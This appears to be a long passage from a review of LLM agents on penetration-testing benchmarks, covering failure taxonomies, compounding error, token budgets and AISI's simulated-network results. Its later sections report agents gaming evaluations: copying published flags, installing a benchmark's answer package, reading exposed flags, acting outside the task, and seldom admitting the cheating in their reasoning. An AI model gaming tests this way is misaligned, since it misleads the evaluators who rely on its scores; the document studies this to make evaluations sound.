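An agent can lose track of a finding because the scaffold drops old text to save space, or because the model overlooks text that is still in its context. Suppose an agent finds a password on a file server. Eighty actions later, it reaches a login page that would accept that password but starts guessing instead. Large context windows do not fully prevent this. In *AutoPT*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested agents on known web vulnerabilities and found that GPT-4o's 128,000-token window still overflowed in 16 of 86 failed ReAct runs, partly because the agent read whole web pages, including the code that controls their appearance. When Deng and colleagues tested models with windows more than 40% full, 42% of the errors came from ignoring earlier information, 31% from inventing tool output, and the rest from plausible but wrong commands.

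An agent commits too early when it pursues the first plausible attack without checking for easier ones. It cannot reliably estimate whether a path needs three more steps or thirty. On one practice machine, PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords, tried 47 times to crack them and never considered another way past the login page. Deng and colleagues found that PentestGPT took an average of 12.4 steps down a path before changing course, compared with 5.1 for PentestGPT v2. Models also tend to choose common attacks. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested its own agent on 10 newly released practice machines. On one of them, the agent tried a series of well-known attacks and missed the unusual one that would have worked.

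Endless reconnaissance is the opposite mistake. Each scan returns something new, so the agent appears to be making progress, but it has no way to tell when it knows enough to attack. *Big Enough to Break Out* describes three runs of Claude Opus 5 on a long practice machine, all of which used up their allowed number of decisions. Each run had 56 to 59 tasks, nearly all of which explored or tested the same two services. The final records show no exploitation attempts in two of the runs and four failed attempts in the third. The agent never repeated a task exactly, but it kept dividing the same work into smaller tasks.

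Repetition also appeared in the original ReAct study and in NetSecGame. Software can easily catch it when the actions are identical, but small variations are harder to detect. Wu and colleagues saw agents get stuck on minor errors in this way. When a test for an irrelevant flaw returned a "not found" error, the agent kept changing the encoding or the order of the parameters. They point out that even a junior tester would try something else after one or two failures. The agent could also lose track of its earlier progress while working on these details.

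Li and colleagues counted wasted commands, such as those that repeated earlier work or continued after three failures in a row. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, each of the three systems wasted about a third of its commands. But PentestGPT v2 issued 3,243 commands across the ten machines, compared with 1,809 for MazeRunner and 1,736 for Claude Code, so it wasted many more in total.

A malformed action is one that a tool or the scaffold cannot accept. The agent may have the right idea but use an option that the tool does not have. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) attributes 42 of 182 failed runs to output that the scaffold could not read, which used up rounds without producing any action. Such output caused half of one agent's failures, so the fit between a model and its scaffold probably matters as much as the model's general ability.

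Agents also state things that no observation supports. An agent might submit a login form, get the same page back and record that it has logged in. Every later step then relies on access the agent does not have. Yao and colleagues found that none of ReAct's failures on trivia questions came from invented facts, but a target's responses are often harder to interpret than a Wikipedia article. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, one agent treated the description of a vulnerability as a working exploit.

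Finally, the agent usually decides when to finish, so it can stop too soon if it wrongly judges that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, one locally run coding model often declared the attack complete before it had exploited every service, and it quit within three rounds in 21% of its runs. Rules against repetition can also make an agent give up too soon. PentestGPT v2 failed on one machine because, after three unsuccessful attempts, its planner dropped the service it needed to exploit. The planner could not distinguish an attack path that would never work from one that required an unfamiliar method.

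### Coding 200 failed runs

Deng and colleagues tried to separate failures that better engineering could fix from those it could not. They took 200 traces of failed runs, 40 from each of the five systems they had compared. Two researchers labeled the traces independently, then settled their disagreements through discussion.

A failure counted as a capability gap if the agent had identified the right attack but could not carry it out. These gaps made up 42% of failures: 26% involved a missing tool or incorrect syntax, and 16% involved misread output or missing knowledge. The other 58% were planning or memory problems, in which the agent used its tools successfully but could not work through the task. Forgetting accounted for 18% of all failures, premature commitment for 16%, and an imbalance between exploring and attacking for 12%. In the remaining 12%, the agent completed individual stages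 but failed to connect them.

The types of failure differed between short and long tasks. On the short XBOW web puzzles, 68% of failures were capability gaps. On GOAD, where a successful attack needs a chain of five to ten steps, 79% were planning or memory problems. This makes sense because an agent has little to keep track of in a three-step task. However, GOAD also differs from the web puzzles in its software and the knowledge it requires, so length may not explain the whole difference.

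The overall split of 42% to 58% therefore reflects the choice of tasks as much as the agents. Most of the available targets were web puzzles. If the traces had covered the targets in proportion, capability gaps would have made up about 60% of the failures, so the traces must have included a much larger proportion of long tasks.

The experiments by Deng and colleagues only partly support their description of capability gaps as failures that better tools resolve. When they gave PentestGPT the missing documentation, its score on the web puzzles rose from 27% to 38%, a 15% cut in its failures. Later, adding the full set of tool interfaces to the plain loop removed about 30% of its failures. Both figures are far below 68%. The comparison is rough because the systems and models differed, but an agent that gets past a tool problem may still fail later for another reason.

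### Where the categories agree

Huang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash as single agents, along with three multi-part systems built on GPT-4. They sorted failures into three groups: invented commands and syntax errors; looping; and gaps in tools and tasks, such as missed hints and difficulty with privilege escalation.

Wu and colleagues counted wrong commands, tool failures, context limits, refusals by the model and giving up early. Li and colleagues used five classes: planning errors, forgotten clues, giving up early, code that did not work, and failure to find information. They applied these to the 56 of 60 runs that did not gain full control of the target. The table shows how the four schemes correspond. A run can count more than once in the last two columns. The figures for Wu and colleagues are for GPT-4o with ReAct.

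| Problem | Deng and colleagues, 200 runs | Huang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, 86 runs | Li and colleagues, 56 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 18% | A cause of looping and of gaps | 19% | 18% |
| Committing too early | 16% | No separate category | Described, not counted | Part of planning errors (52%) |
| Endless reconnaissance | 12% | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category |
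| Repetition | No separate category | Looping | Described, not counted | Counted by command, not by run |
| Malformed or unsuccessful actions | 26%, including missing tools | Grouped with invented commands | 19% wrong commands, 26% tool failures | 38% |
| Invented facts | No separate category | Grouped with syntax errors | No separate category | Part of planning errors |
| Stopping too soon | No separate category | Grouped with looping | 76% | 21% |

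All four schemes cover forgetting, badly executed actions and staying on an unproductive path. The three figures for forgetting are almost identical, but this is partly a coincidence, because Wu and colleagues counted runs that reached the context limit, while the other two groups counted runs that lost a useful finding.

The schemes for classifying failures disagree most about stopping too soon. Wu and colleagues found it was the most common problem in their GPT-4o runs, while Deng and colleagues have no category for it. The scaffold explains some of the variation. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a task tree, the share of failed runs in which it gave up early fell from 76% to 42%, but wrong commands rose from 19% to 66%. They also describe agents getting stuck on small errors, but their table of causes has no row for this, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

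Results from Huang and colleagues also suggest that scaffolds can cause failures. They list getting stuck in a loop as a reason for 50% of failures by AutoAttacker, a system built on GPT-4, and for none by GPT-4 as a single agent. AutoAttacker completed 25.9% of the subtasks, while GPT-4 alone completed 72.7%. This gap is large enough to matter, although it is only approximate because people sometimes intervened in the runs.

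The choice of test also determines which failure categories appear. All six agents in that study failed every task that involved intercepting network traffic, because they could not react quickly enough to changes. The other three schemes have no category for this failure, and none of the four has one for actions outside the assigned task, which matter much more on real systems.

### How reliable the labels are

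None of the four studies reports how often its coders agreed on why a run failed before discussing their decisions. Coders could easily disagree, because the boundaries between failure categories are unclear. An agent that tries 47 times to crack a password has committed too early, repeated itself and perhaps forgotten an alternative. Li and colleagues avoid having to choose one category by allowing several labels per run. But they were also judging their own system against its rivals, and they found planning errors in 5 of its 17 failed runs, compared with 11 of 20 for Claude Code and 13 of 19 for PentestGPT v2.

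Huang and colleagues also assign root causes, which are best read as informed guesses because most of them can't be identified from a trace. They attribute 57% of invented commands and syntax errors to ambiguous prompts, 30% to a gradual drift in the generated text and 13% to randomness in how the model picks each token. They attribute 68% of looping cases to the lack of a stopping condition. To show that randomness caused an error, for example, a researcher would have to run the same step many times under different settings, and the study describes no such test. Its percentages for individual failure reasons add up to 91% for GPT-4 and 251% for AutoAttacker, and it doesn't explain what they are percentages of.

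Researchers increasingly use language models to label failures, which makes larger samples possible. In *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026), people checked a sample of such labels and confirmed 80.5% of them. That rate is high enough to identify the common problems but too low to establish small differences in how often they occur.

Some apparent agent failures are caused by the infrastructure around the agent. An earlier draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* treated many of Claude's short runs as refusals to attack. According to the logs, Anthropic's servers had been overloaded and returned errors to 91 of 1,135 requests. These errors made up at least 30% of the steps in 32 of Claude's 100 runs.

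The way a run ends can also be misleading about why it failed. *Reveree* (2026) examined 852 failed attempts at reverse engineering. Half ended when the agent exhausted its budget, a quarter when it gave up and only 4% with a tool error. Some runs succeeded with a bigger budget, but others exhausted that too or hit a different limit. A comparison of failed and successful runs suggested that the main obstacle was understanding the details of the program.

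### The arithmetic of compounding error

Long tasks would fail more often than short ones even if agents had no particular weakness in planning. Suppose an attack needs $N$ steps in order, the agent completes each one correctly with probability $p$, and a single error ruins the run. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

$$P = p^N$$

AISI's simulated corporate network has 32 steps. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step would finish all 32 about 19% of the time ($0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$). At 99% per step, it would finish about 72.5% of the time, almost four times as often. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why agents that do well on short tasks can fail almost every long one.

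The formula assumes that no error can be repaired, which is too pessimistic. Most errors in a penetration test are harmless if the agent notices them. A rejected password costs one action, and the agent can try something else. Let $r$ be the probability that the agent notices an error and repairs it before it does lasting damage. The effective reliability of each step is then

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r$$

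If each step succeeds with probability $p = 0.95$ and the agent repairs a fraction $r = 0.5$ of its errors, each step becomes 97.5% reliable. Repairing four out of five errors raises this to 99%, the same as lowering the error rate from 5% to 1% with no repair.

| Steps in the chain | 95% per step, no repair | 95% per step, half of errors repaired | 95% per step, four in five repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
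| 3 | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| 32 | 19% | 44% | 72% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Real steps vary in difficulty, and one hard step can matter more than thirty easy ones. Errors are also not independent. An agent that is perfectly reliable in half its runs and 90% reliable per step in the others still averages 95%, but it finishes a 32-step chain about 52% of the time instead of 19%. Repairs also use time and tokens, so an agent that can fix every error may still run out of budget.

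### Noticing and repairing errors

Direct measurements of $r$ are rare, and the available ones come from general tasks. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later repaired 18.7% of its faulty steps on two tests of tool use. At that rate, the 95% agent's chance of completing 32 steps would rise only from 19% to about 27%. A stronger model may do better. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that long runs fail more because the agent does not notice its first error than because errors are frequent, although its evidence on recovery comes from small samples.

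In many failed runs, the agent had the information it needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace where the error began in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. In runs with countable steps, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through. In 72% of all 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully corrected it. Usually the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form.

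This explains why trying again often fails. If an agent wrongly believes that a password belongs to a certain account, each new attempt will probably fail for the same reason. Wang and colleagues also judged that restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mainly because the fault was often in the plan or the instructions and would have recurred. Their sample contains only failed runs, so we can't tell from it how often agents correct a mistake and go on to succeed.

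Models are unreliable at finding their own errors without new information. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, asking a model to reconsider its reasoning can make the answer worse. In one comparison it cites, the strongest of three models corrected 16.7% of its own errors and the weakest corrected 26.8%, possibly because the strong model's remaining errors are harder. Penetration testing has an advantage because the target provides outside evidence, such as whether a login worked. But a failure rarely reveals its cause, which could be a wrong password, a mistyped request or a service that has stopped responding.

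Researchers have tried remedies such as adding an independent reviewer, checking the agent's beliefs against the target before it relies on them, and limiting repeated attempts. MazeRunner has a separate agent that reviews failed tasks. When Li and colleagues removed this reviewer, the share of subtasks completed on five machines fell from 73.5% to 51.5%, and token use rose by more than 80%. They chose these machines because the full system had already gained access to them. That choice favours the full system, so the true benefit is probably smaller, but a 22-point drop is still good evidence that review helps.

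### Do planning failures persist in stronger models?

Deng and colleagues argue that planning and memory failures share a root cause, which is that agents cannot judge how difficult a path is while they are on it, and that this cause is largely the same across models. If so, better models alone would not solve the problem. Their evidence comes from two comparisons that used models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

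The paper also reports that adding difficulty estimates cut planning and memory failures from 58% to 27%, while capability gaps stayed the same. The 27% can't be a share of the remaining failures, because the two types would then no longer add up to 100%. The figures make sense only as shares of the original number of failures, in which case the estimates prevented about half of the planning and memory failures.

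MazeRunner's results offer some independent support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each had 28 failed runs across the same three systems. Broken code contributed to 7 of Sonnet's failures and 14 of DeepSeek's, while planning errors contributed to 14 and 15. Sonnet wrote better code but was hardly any better at planning. Deng and colleagues had built PentestGPT v2 to prevent planning failures, but most of its unsuccessful runs still included them.

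A problem's large share of failures is weak evidence that it persists. Suppose an agent fails 100 runs, 40 because of tools and 60 because of planning. If a newer model cuts tool failures to 10 and planning failures to 30, planning accounts for 75% of the remaining failures even though it causes half as many as before. To show that planning failures persist, researchers would have to measure how often they occur on the same tasks as models improve.

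In *Big Enough to Break Out*, from September 2026, an older version of PentestGPT running Kimi K2.5 stalled on two practice machines after completing about half of the subtasks. In each of the three stalled runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent kept trying one approach despite having found information that pointed to another. On one machine, the name of a file was the password, but the agent tried the file's contents and then spent about ten rounds guessing logins. These planning failures were not permanent, since a newer version running Claude Opus 4.8 solved both machines, and a third, in every run. However, the model, scaffold and memory all changed together, and solutions to the machines are public, so the study doesn't show what made the difference.

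The study also gave the agent a record of what it had already explored, to test whether forgetting was the real obstacle. The record did not improve the results. The Opus 4.8 agent never repeated a search on these machines, so there was no forgetting to prevent.

Claude Opus 5's three runs on the longer machine, by contrast, show that a strong model can explore indefinitely even when it has lost none of its findings. The scaffold may have contributed, since it made the model choose one small task at a time and showed it only part of the record. A run of the same model in a plain loop on that machine would help show how much the scaffold contributed, but nobody reported one.

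Li and colleagues add that Kimi K3, a newer model, can sometimes make up for the lack of an external planner by interpreting each result and revising its actions, though they give no success rates. The evidence therefore does not establish that planning failures persist however strong the model is, especially since newer models have made progress on long simulated attacks. Such failures were common in models released up to late 2025, and at least one stronger model still had them on a long target. A newer system did not have them on shorter targets that had defeated an older one.

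## 2026: what a captured flag shows

Researchers who read traces have mostly studied why runs failed. They usually counted a run that ended with the right flag as a success without checking how the agent got it. But an agent can get a flag without carrying out the intended attack. The test-maker may have left it where the agent can simply read it. The model may also reproduce it from its training data, find it in a published solution or, very occasionally, guess it.

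In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test is meant to measure and what its makers built. The definition concerns whether the score is valid, not the model's motives. In its own records, CAISI found that agents had looked up *Cybench* solutions online and that some had found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. On a private version of *CVE-Bench*, agents crashed the target server without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a *Cybench* flag at least once, but none guessed correctly.

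At least 0.3% of CAISI's *Cybench* runs and 4.8% of its *CVE-Bench* runs succeeded by cheating. Studies in 2026 found much higher rates, partly because they used newer models and broader definitions of cheating.

### Tracing 1,056 flags to their source

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues introduced CTF-ABACUS, a system that uses an agent's trace to work out how the agent obtained each flag. They ran six models on 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, *Cybench*, Hack The Box and a small set called CTFTiny. Every model used D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which a planner assigns work to other agents. Each attempt could cost up to three dollars. The 1,435 attempts produced 1,056 correct flags.

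CTF-ABACUS first arranges the steps of the planner and its helpers in a single sequence. A language model then labels each step with a phase of a penetration test and a technique, such as probing a live service. Ordinary software can find where the flag first appeared and when the agent submitted it, but a model has to judge which step, if any, first exploited the target. If that step came before the flag appeared in the target's output, the run counts as a demonstrated exploit. If the flag came from the target without an exploit, Milner and colleagues treat it as exposed. A flag can also first appear in material from an outside source or in the agent's own reasoning.

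Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol separately judged every run. The main results use Claude's labels, even though it was also one of the six models tested. Security researchers then judged a sample of 92 cases without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the system's "demonstrated exploit" labels and 86.7% of its "exposed flag" labels. Those percentages imply that the sample contained only about 15 cases labeled as exposed flags, so the error rate for that category is very uncertain.

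People also reviewed all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning. In 115, the model had worked out the flag without running anything that produced it. It had remembered the flag in nine and guessed it in one.

Overall, 72.9% of the flags followed a demonstrated exploit, 10.9% were worked out through reasoning, and 16.2% had neither kind of support. The share with a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% to 87% across the four benchmarks. The table's figures differ slightly because they are medians for the six models.

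| Benchmark | Attempts that produced the flag | Flags backed by a demonstrated exploit | Techniques used per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% | 5.5 |
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% | 6.5 |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% | 2.5 |
| *Cybench* | 36% | 62% | 9.0 |

Most of the unsupported flags (151) had been exposed, while 17 were ones the agent had remembered or looked up. In one of the 17, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was meant to examine, so it remarked that the challenge was well known and wrote down the correct flag. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target and found the organisers' published solution instead. Ordinary scoring counts both runs as successes, although neither agent attacked the target.

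Counting only demonstrated exploits lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. These figures must be percentage points, because the totals fell from about three-quarters of attempts to a little over half, a relative drop of 27%. This scoring is arguably too strict, since deducing a flag can take skill. Including deduced flags would raise the supported share from 72.9% to 83.8%.

The stricter scoring also changed the order of the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It ranged from 0.88 on *Cybench* to −0.06 on Hack The Box. But with only six models, a few close scores can change a ranking considerably. The choice of model explained about 0.2% of the variation between runs, no more than chance would produce, while the choice of benchmark explained 3.7%. So there is little evidence that some of these models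 relied on shortcuts much more than others.

Removing a few badly made challenges would not solve the problem. At least one model recovered the flag in 196 of the 240 challenges, and in 40.3% of those 196, some flags followed a demonstrated exploit and others did not. Only five challenges exposed the flag to every model.

### How agents spend their steps

In the same traces, reconnaissance took 52% of the agents' steps, analysing weaknesses 19%, exploitation 15% and post-exploitation less than 2%. The low figure for post-exploitation is unsurprising because most puzzles end once the agent has the flag. The large share for reconnaissance does not by itself show that the agents wasted steps, since an agent has to understand a puzzle before attacking it and the study has no human traces for comparison.

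The agents used the widest range of methods when analysing weaknesses, with 126 different techniques. Exploitation was more uniform. Except in web challenges, the agents usually wrote and ran a script that solved the puzzle.

Agents used the most techniques on *Cybench*, where they recovered the fewest flags. Milner and colleagues conclude that agents do best with a moderate range of techniques and that those on *Cybench* were switching between them unproductively. A simpler explanation is that *Cybench* is harder, so the first attack fails more often and the agent has to try others. Comparing four benchmarks of different difficulty cannot show whether using more techniques helps or harms. Among runs that recovered a flag, those with a demonstrated exploit used slightly more techniques (5.2) than those that took a shortcut (4.3).

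### Remembered and looked-up answers

The count of 17 remembered or looked-up flags probably understates the role of memory. A model that remembers how to solve a puzzle can use that solution to carry out a real exploit, which CTF-ABACUS will count as demonstrated. Palisade's 2024 check had the same limitation.

Unpublished challenges avoid the problem. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered agents in five live competitions during 2025. The agents shared one team account, and the software forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge, so that the agents would not distort the rankings. Lee and colleagues ran each of two scaffolds, D-CIPHER and EnIGMA, with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and allowed three attempts per challenge. On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of 180 challenges from 2017 to 2023. All six combinations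 did better on the older set.

Memorization is a plausible reason for the gap, because solutions to many of the older puzzles were online before the models' training data ended. But the live puzzles may also have been harder. Ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, suggest that the two sets were broadly comparable in difficulty, though Lee and colleagues consider the ratings too coarse to settle the question. The three models are old, so the gap may differ for current ones.

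In a second experiment, the researchers told D-CIPHER not to use any earlier knowledge of the challenge. Its success rate on the older puzzles fell from 13.6% to 9.7% across two models. They interpret the drop as a sign of contamination, but it is weak evidence. An instruction cannot remove what a model learned in training, and telling it to rely only on its own reasoning may also reduce its use of ordinary security knowledge.

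Web search had a clearer effect. When Lee and colleagues added it to D-CIPHER, the success rate on the older puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying a flag directly. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained the answers. The gain amounts to about 62 extra solutions across the three models, so copying could account for most of it. But some searches were legitimate, since human competitors also look up techniques during a contest.

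Another way to test for memory is to remove the information an agent needs to solve the task. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, did this with a public exercise in investigating attacks, where the answers should come from security logs. Given the questions without the logs, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50% to 55% of the points, while three other models earned 13% to 18%. If the questions were easy to guess, the capable models should have had more similar scores. The exercise tests defence, but researchers could use the same check on attack puzzles.

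### Agents that break the rules

Looking up an answer is more serious when the rules forbid it. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests, by going outside the task or doing something the rules prohibited. AISI checked five models, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI attributes partly to differences in training.

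When AISI asked the models about an attempt to cheat, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI reviews traces by hand before publishing its capability results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. AISI's *Incident Report* on a July 2026 evaluation describes how unauthorised actions can also extend beyond the test.

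Clear rules can reduce cheating considerably. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models web search and 23 medium-difficulty *Cybench* challenges. They ran each model once without a rule against cheating, once with a simple rule and once with a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure.

| Instructions | Challenges passed | Passed with signs of cheating | Passed without |
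|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 132 |
| Simple rule | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 174 |
| Warning of automatic failure | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 174 |

The simple-rule row covers 21 models because one model's run was invalid. The 37.1% is a share of successful runs. As a share of all runs, which is how CAISI's 0.3% is calculated, the figure is about 15%. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted searching for the solution as cheating, even if the search did not supply the answer.

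Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges without a rule, but only eight of them cleanly. With the simple rule it passed 20, all cleanly. The researchers estimate that scores can vary by about four challenges between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase in clean passes. An agent that takes a shortcut may therefore be able to solve the challenge without it. This means that counting only clean passes can understate what an agent can do, even though the ordinary pass rate can overstate it.

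### What a sound test would record

Most of these studies rely on models as judges. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, compared two model judges with human graders on several benchmarks, mostly outside security. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the runs in which the agent had improper access to an answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%. Their scores imply that about 40% of GPT-5.4's warnings and about 60% of Sonnet's were correct. On *CVE-Bench*, the judges marked almost every run as suspicious, probably because seeking forbidden information is part of the task.

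The human labels are also imperfect. The graders could see the judges' verdicts in the final test, and Mohl and colleagues think the graders may have missed some violations. Some cases were hard to classify. In one, a model used a secret key it had apparently memorized from a public program. A real attacker could have known the key too, and neither the judges nor the human grader could determine whether using it was cheating.

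Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that judges can favour longer answers and the work of models similar to themselves. Judges also struggle with long traces. Kouremetis and colleagues' judge overlooked evidence in traces of more than 100 messages, so they added a keyword search and human review. Keywords alone are not enough, because the same command can be part of a proper analysis or simply reveal an exposed flag. When Milner and colleagues tried to classify flags by the command that first revealed them, their detector marked 28% of the supported flags and 29% of the unsupported ones as suspicious.

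A sound test would therefore keep the whole trace, including all tool output, and record where the flag first appeared and what the agent had done to the target before then. It would also state the rules and the level of internet access, and report demonstrated exploits separately from the total. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using several judges and giving them the intended solution, which made CAISI's judges more reliable. People should check a sample of the runs the judges considered clean as well as those they marked. *Transect* (2026), a tool for summarising long traces, makes such checks easier by linking its reports to the original steps.

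The test can also collect evidence during the run. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to label each finding as an observation, an untested idea, a confirmed fact, a working exploit or a demonstrated effect. The system then compares the agent's path with a reference solution. This gives more detail than a flag, but the agent chooses the labels, so a reviewer still has to check them against the trace.

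A missing flag can also mislead, so refusals and technical faults need separate counts. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on *Cybench* in runs where it refused 90.6% of the attempts. It scored 87.2% in later runs, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account.

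## 2026: long attacks on simulated networks

Until April 2026, no model had completed a whole attack on a simulated company network in AISI's tests. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run they finished. Nobody was defending these networks, and the models had other advantages that a real attacker might lack.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

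AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small company network with weak defences. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it has around 20 hosts spread over four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts without credentials but already has network access, so the range doesn't test the first break-in from outside. The agent has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move from host to host and finally reach a protected database. AISI divides this route into 32 steps so it can measure how far an unsuccessful run got.

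Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. It has only seven steps, but an agent has to get through office-type systems before it reaches the industrial equipment.

In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven unsuccessful ones averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

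OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint had also completed Cooling Tower.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
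| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with about 31% to 83%. The two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore have been equally good at The Last Ones, and there is no reason to rank GPT-5.5 below the earlier one. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

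Even a real rise in successful runs from 30% to 60% could come from a small gain in reliability at each step, because errors compound over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, the reliability of each step would need to rise only from about 96.3% to 98.4%.

Both models did much better on separate puzzles. The Decoder reports success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest category of CTFs. AISI's April report put Mythos Preview at 73% on expert-level puzzles, so gaps of a few points between models mean very little. The larger gap, between about 70% on expert puzzles and 20% to 30% on The Last Ones, fits the view that connecting many steps is harder than performing them separately, although the range and the puzzles also require different skills.

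### How the token budget changes the score

A run on one of these ranges could use up to 100 million tokens. The number of steps Mythos Preview completed was still rising at that limit, and AISI expected it to rise further with a larger budget. The reported scores therefore depend on the token budget, and a model that failed might have succeeded with more tokens.

The token budget mattered less with earlier models, which soon stopped making progress, so extra tokens mostly made failed runs more expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. AISI let each run use up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

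AISI found that the success rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If $S(T)$ is the success rate with a budget of $T$ tokens, then

$$S(T) \approx S(T_0) + b \log_2 \frac{T}{T_0}$$

Here $T_0$ is a starting budget and $b$ is the number of percentage points gained each time the budget doubles. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

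Each run had a modest cost, but the total becomes large because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI's runs averaged about $10 with the 50-million-token limit, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost less than $1 on easy tasks and close to $100 on a few of the hardest.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, this figure is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Suppose ten attempts at 10 dollars each produce two successes, or 50 dollars per success. If doubling the budget doubles the cost of each attempt but produces only one more success, the cost per success rises to about 67 dollars. An attacker with limited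 money might prefer the smaller budget, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should use the larger one.

An agent's ability to use a large token budget also depends on its scaffold. Fifty million tokens would not fit in these models' context windows, so AISI used a compaction tool that condensed the history and let the agent keep track of more of it. AISI could not measure precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends substantially on the model.

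These results may not apply to other work. AISI notes that research by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests larger budgets may stop helping on some software-engineering tasks.

### Measuring progress in human time

AISI also tracks progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model can complete with a chosen probability. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in AISI's test and the model could use 2.5 million tokens.

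AISI calculates a horizon by assigning every task a human completion time and looking at how often a model succeeds on tasks of different lengths. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI did not include its ranges because it had only two at the time.

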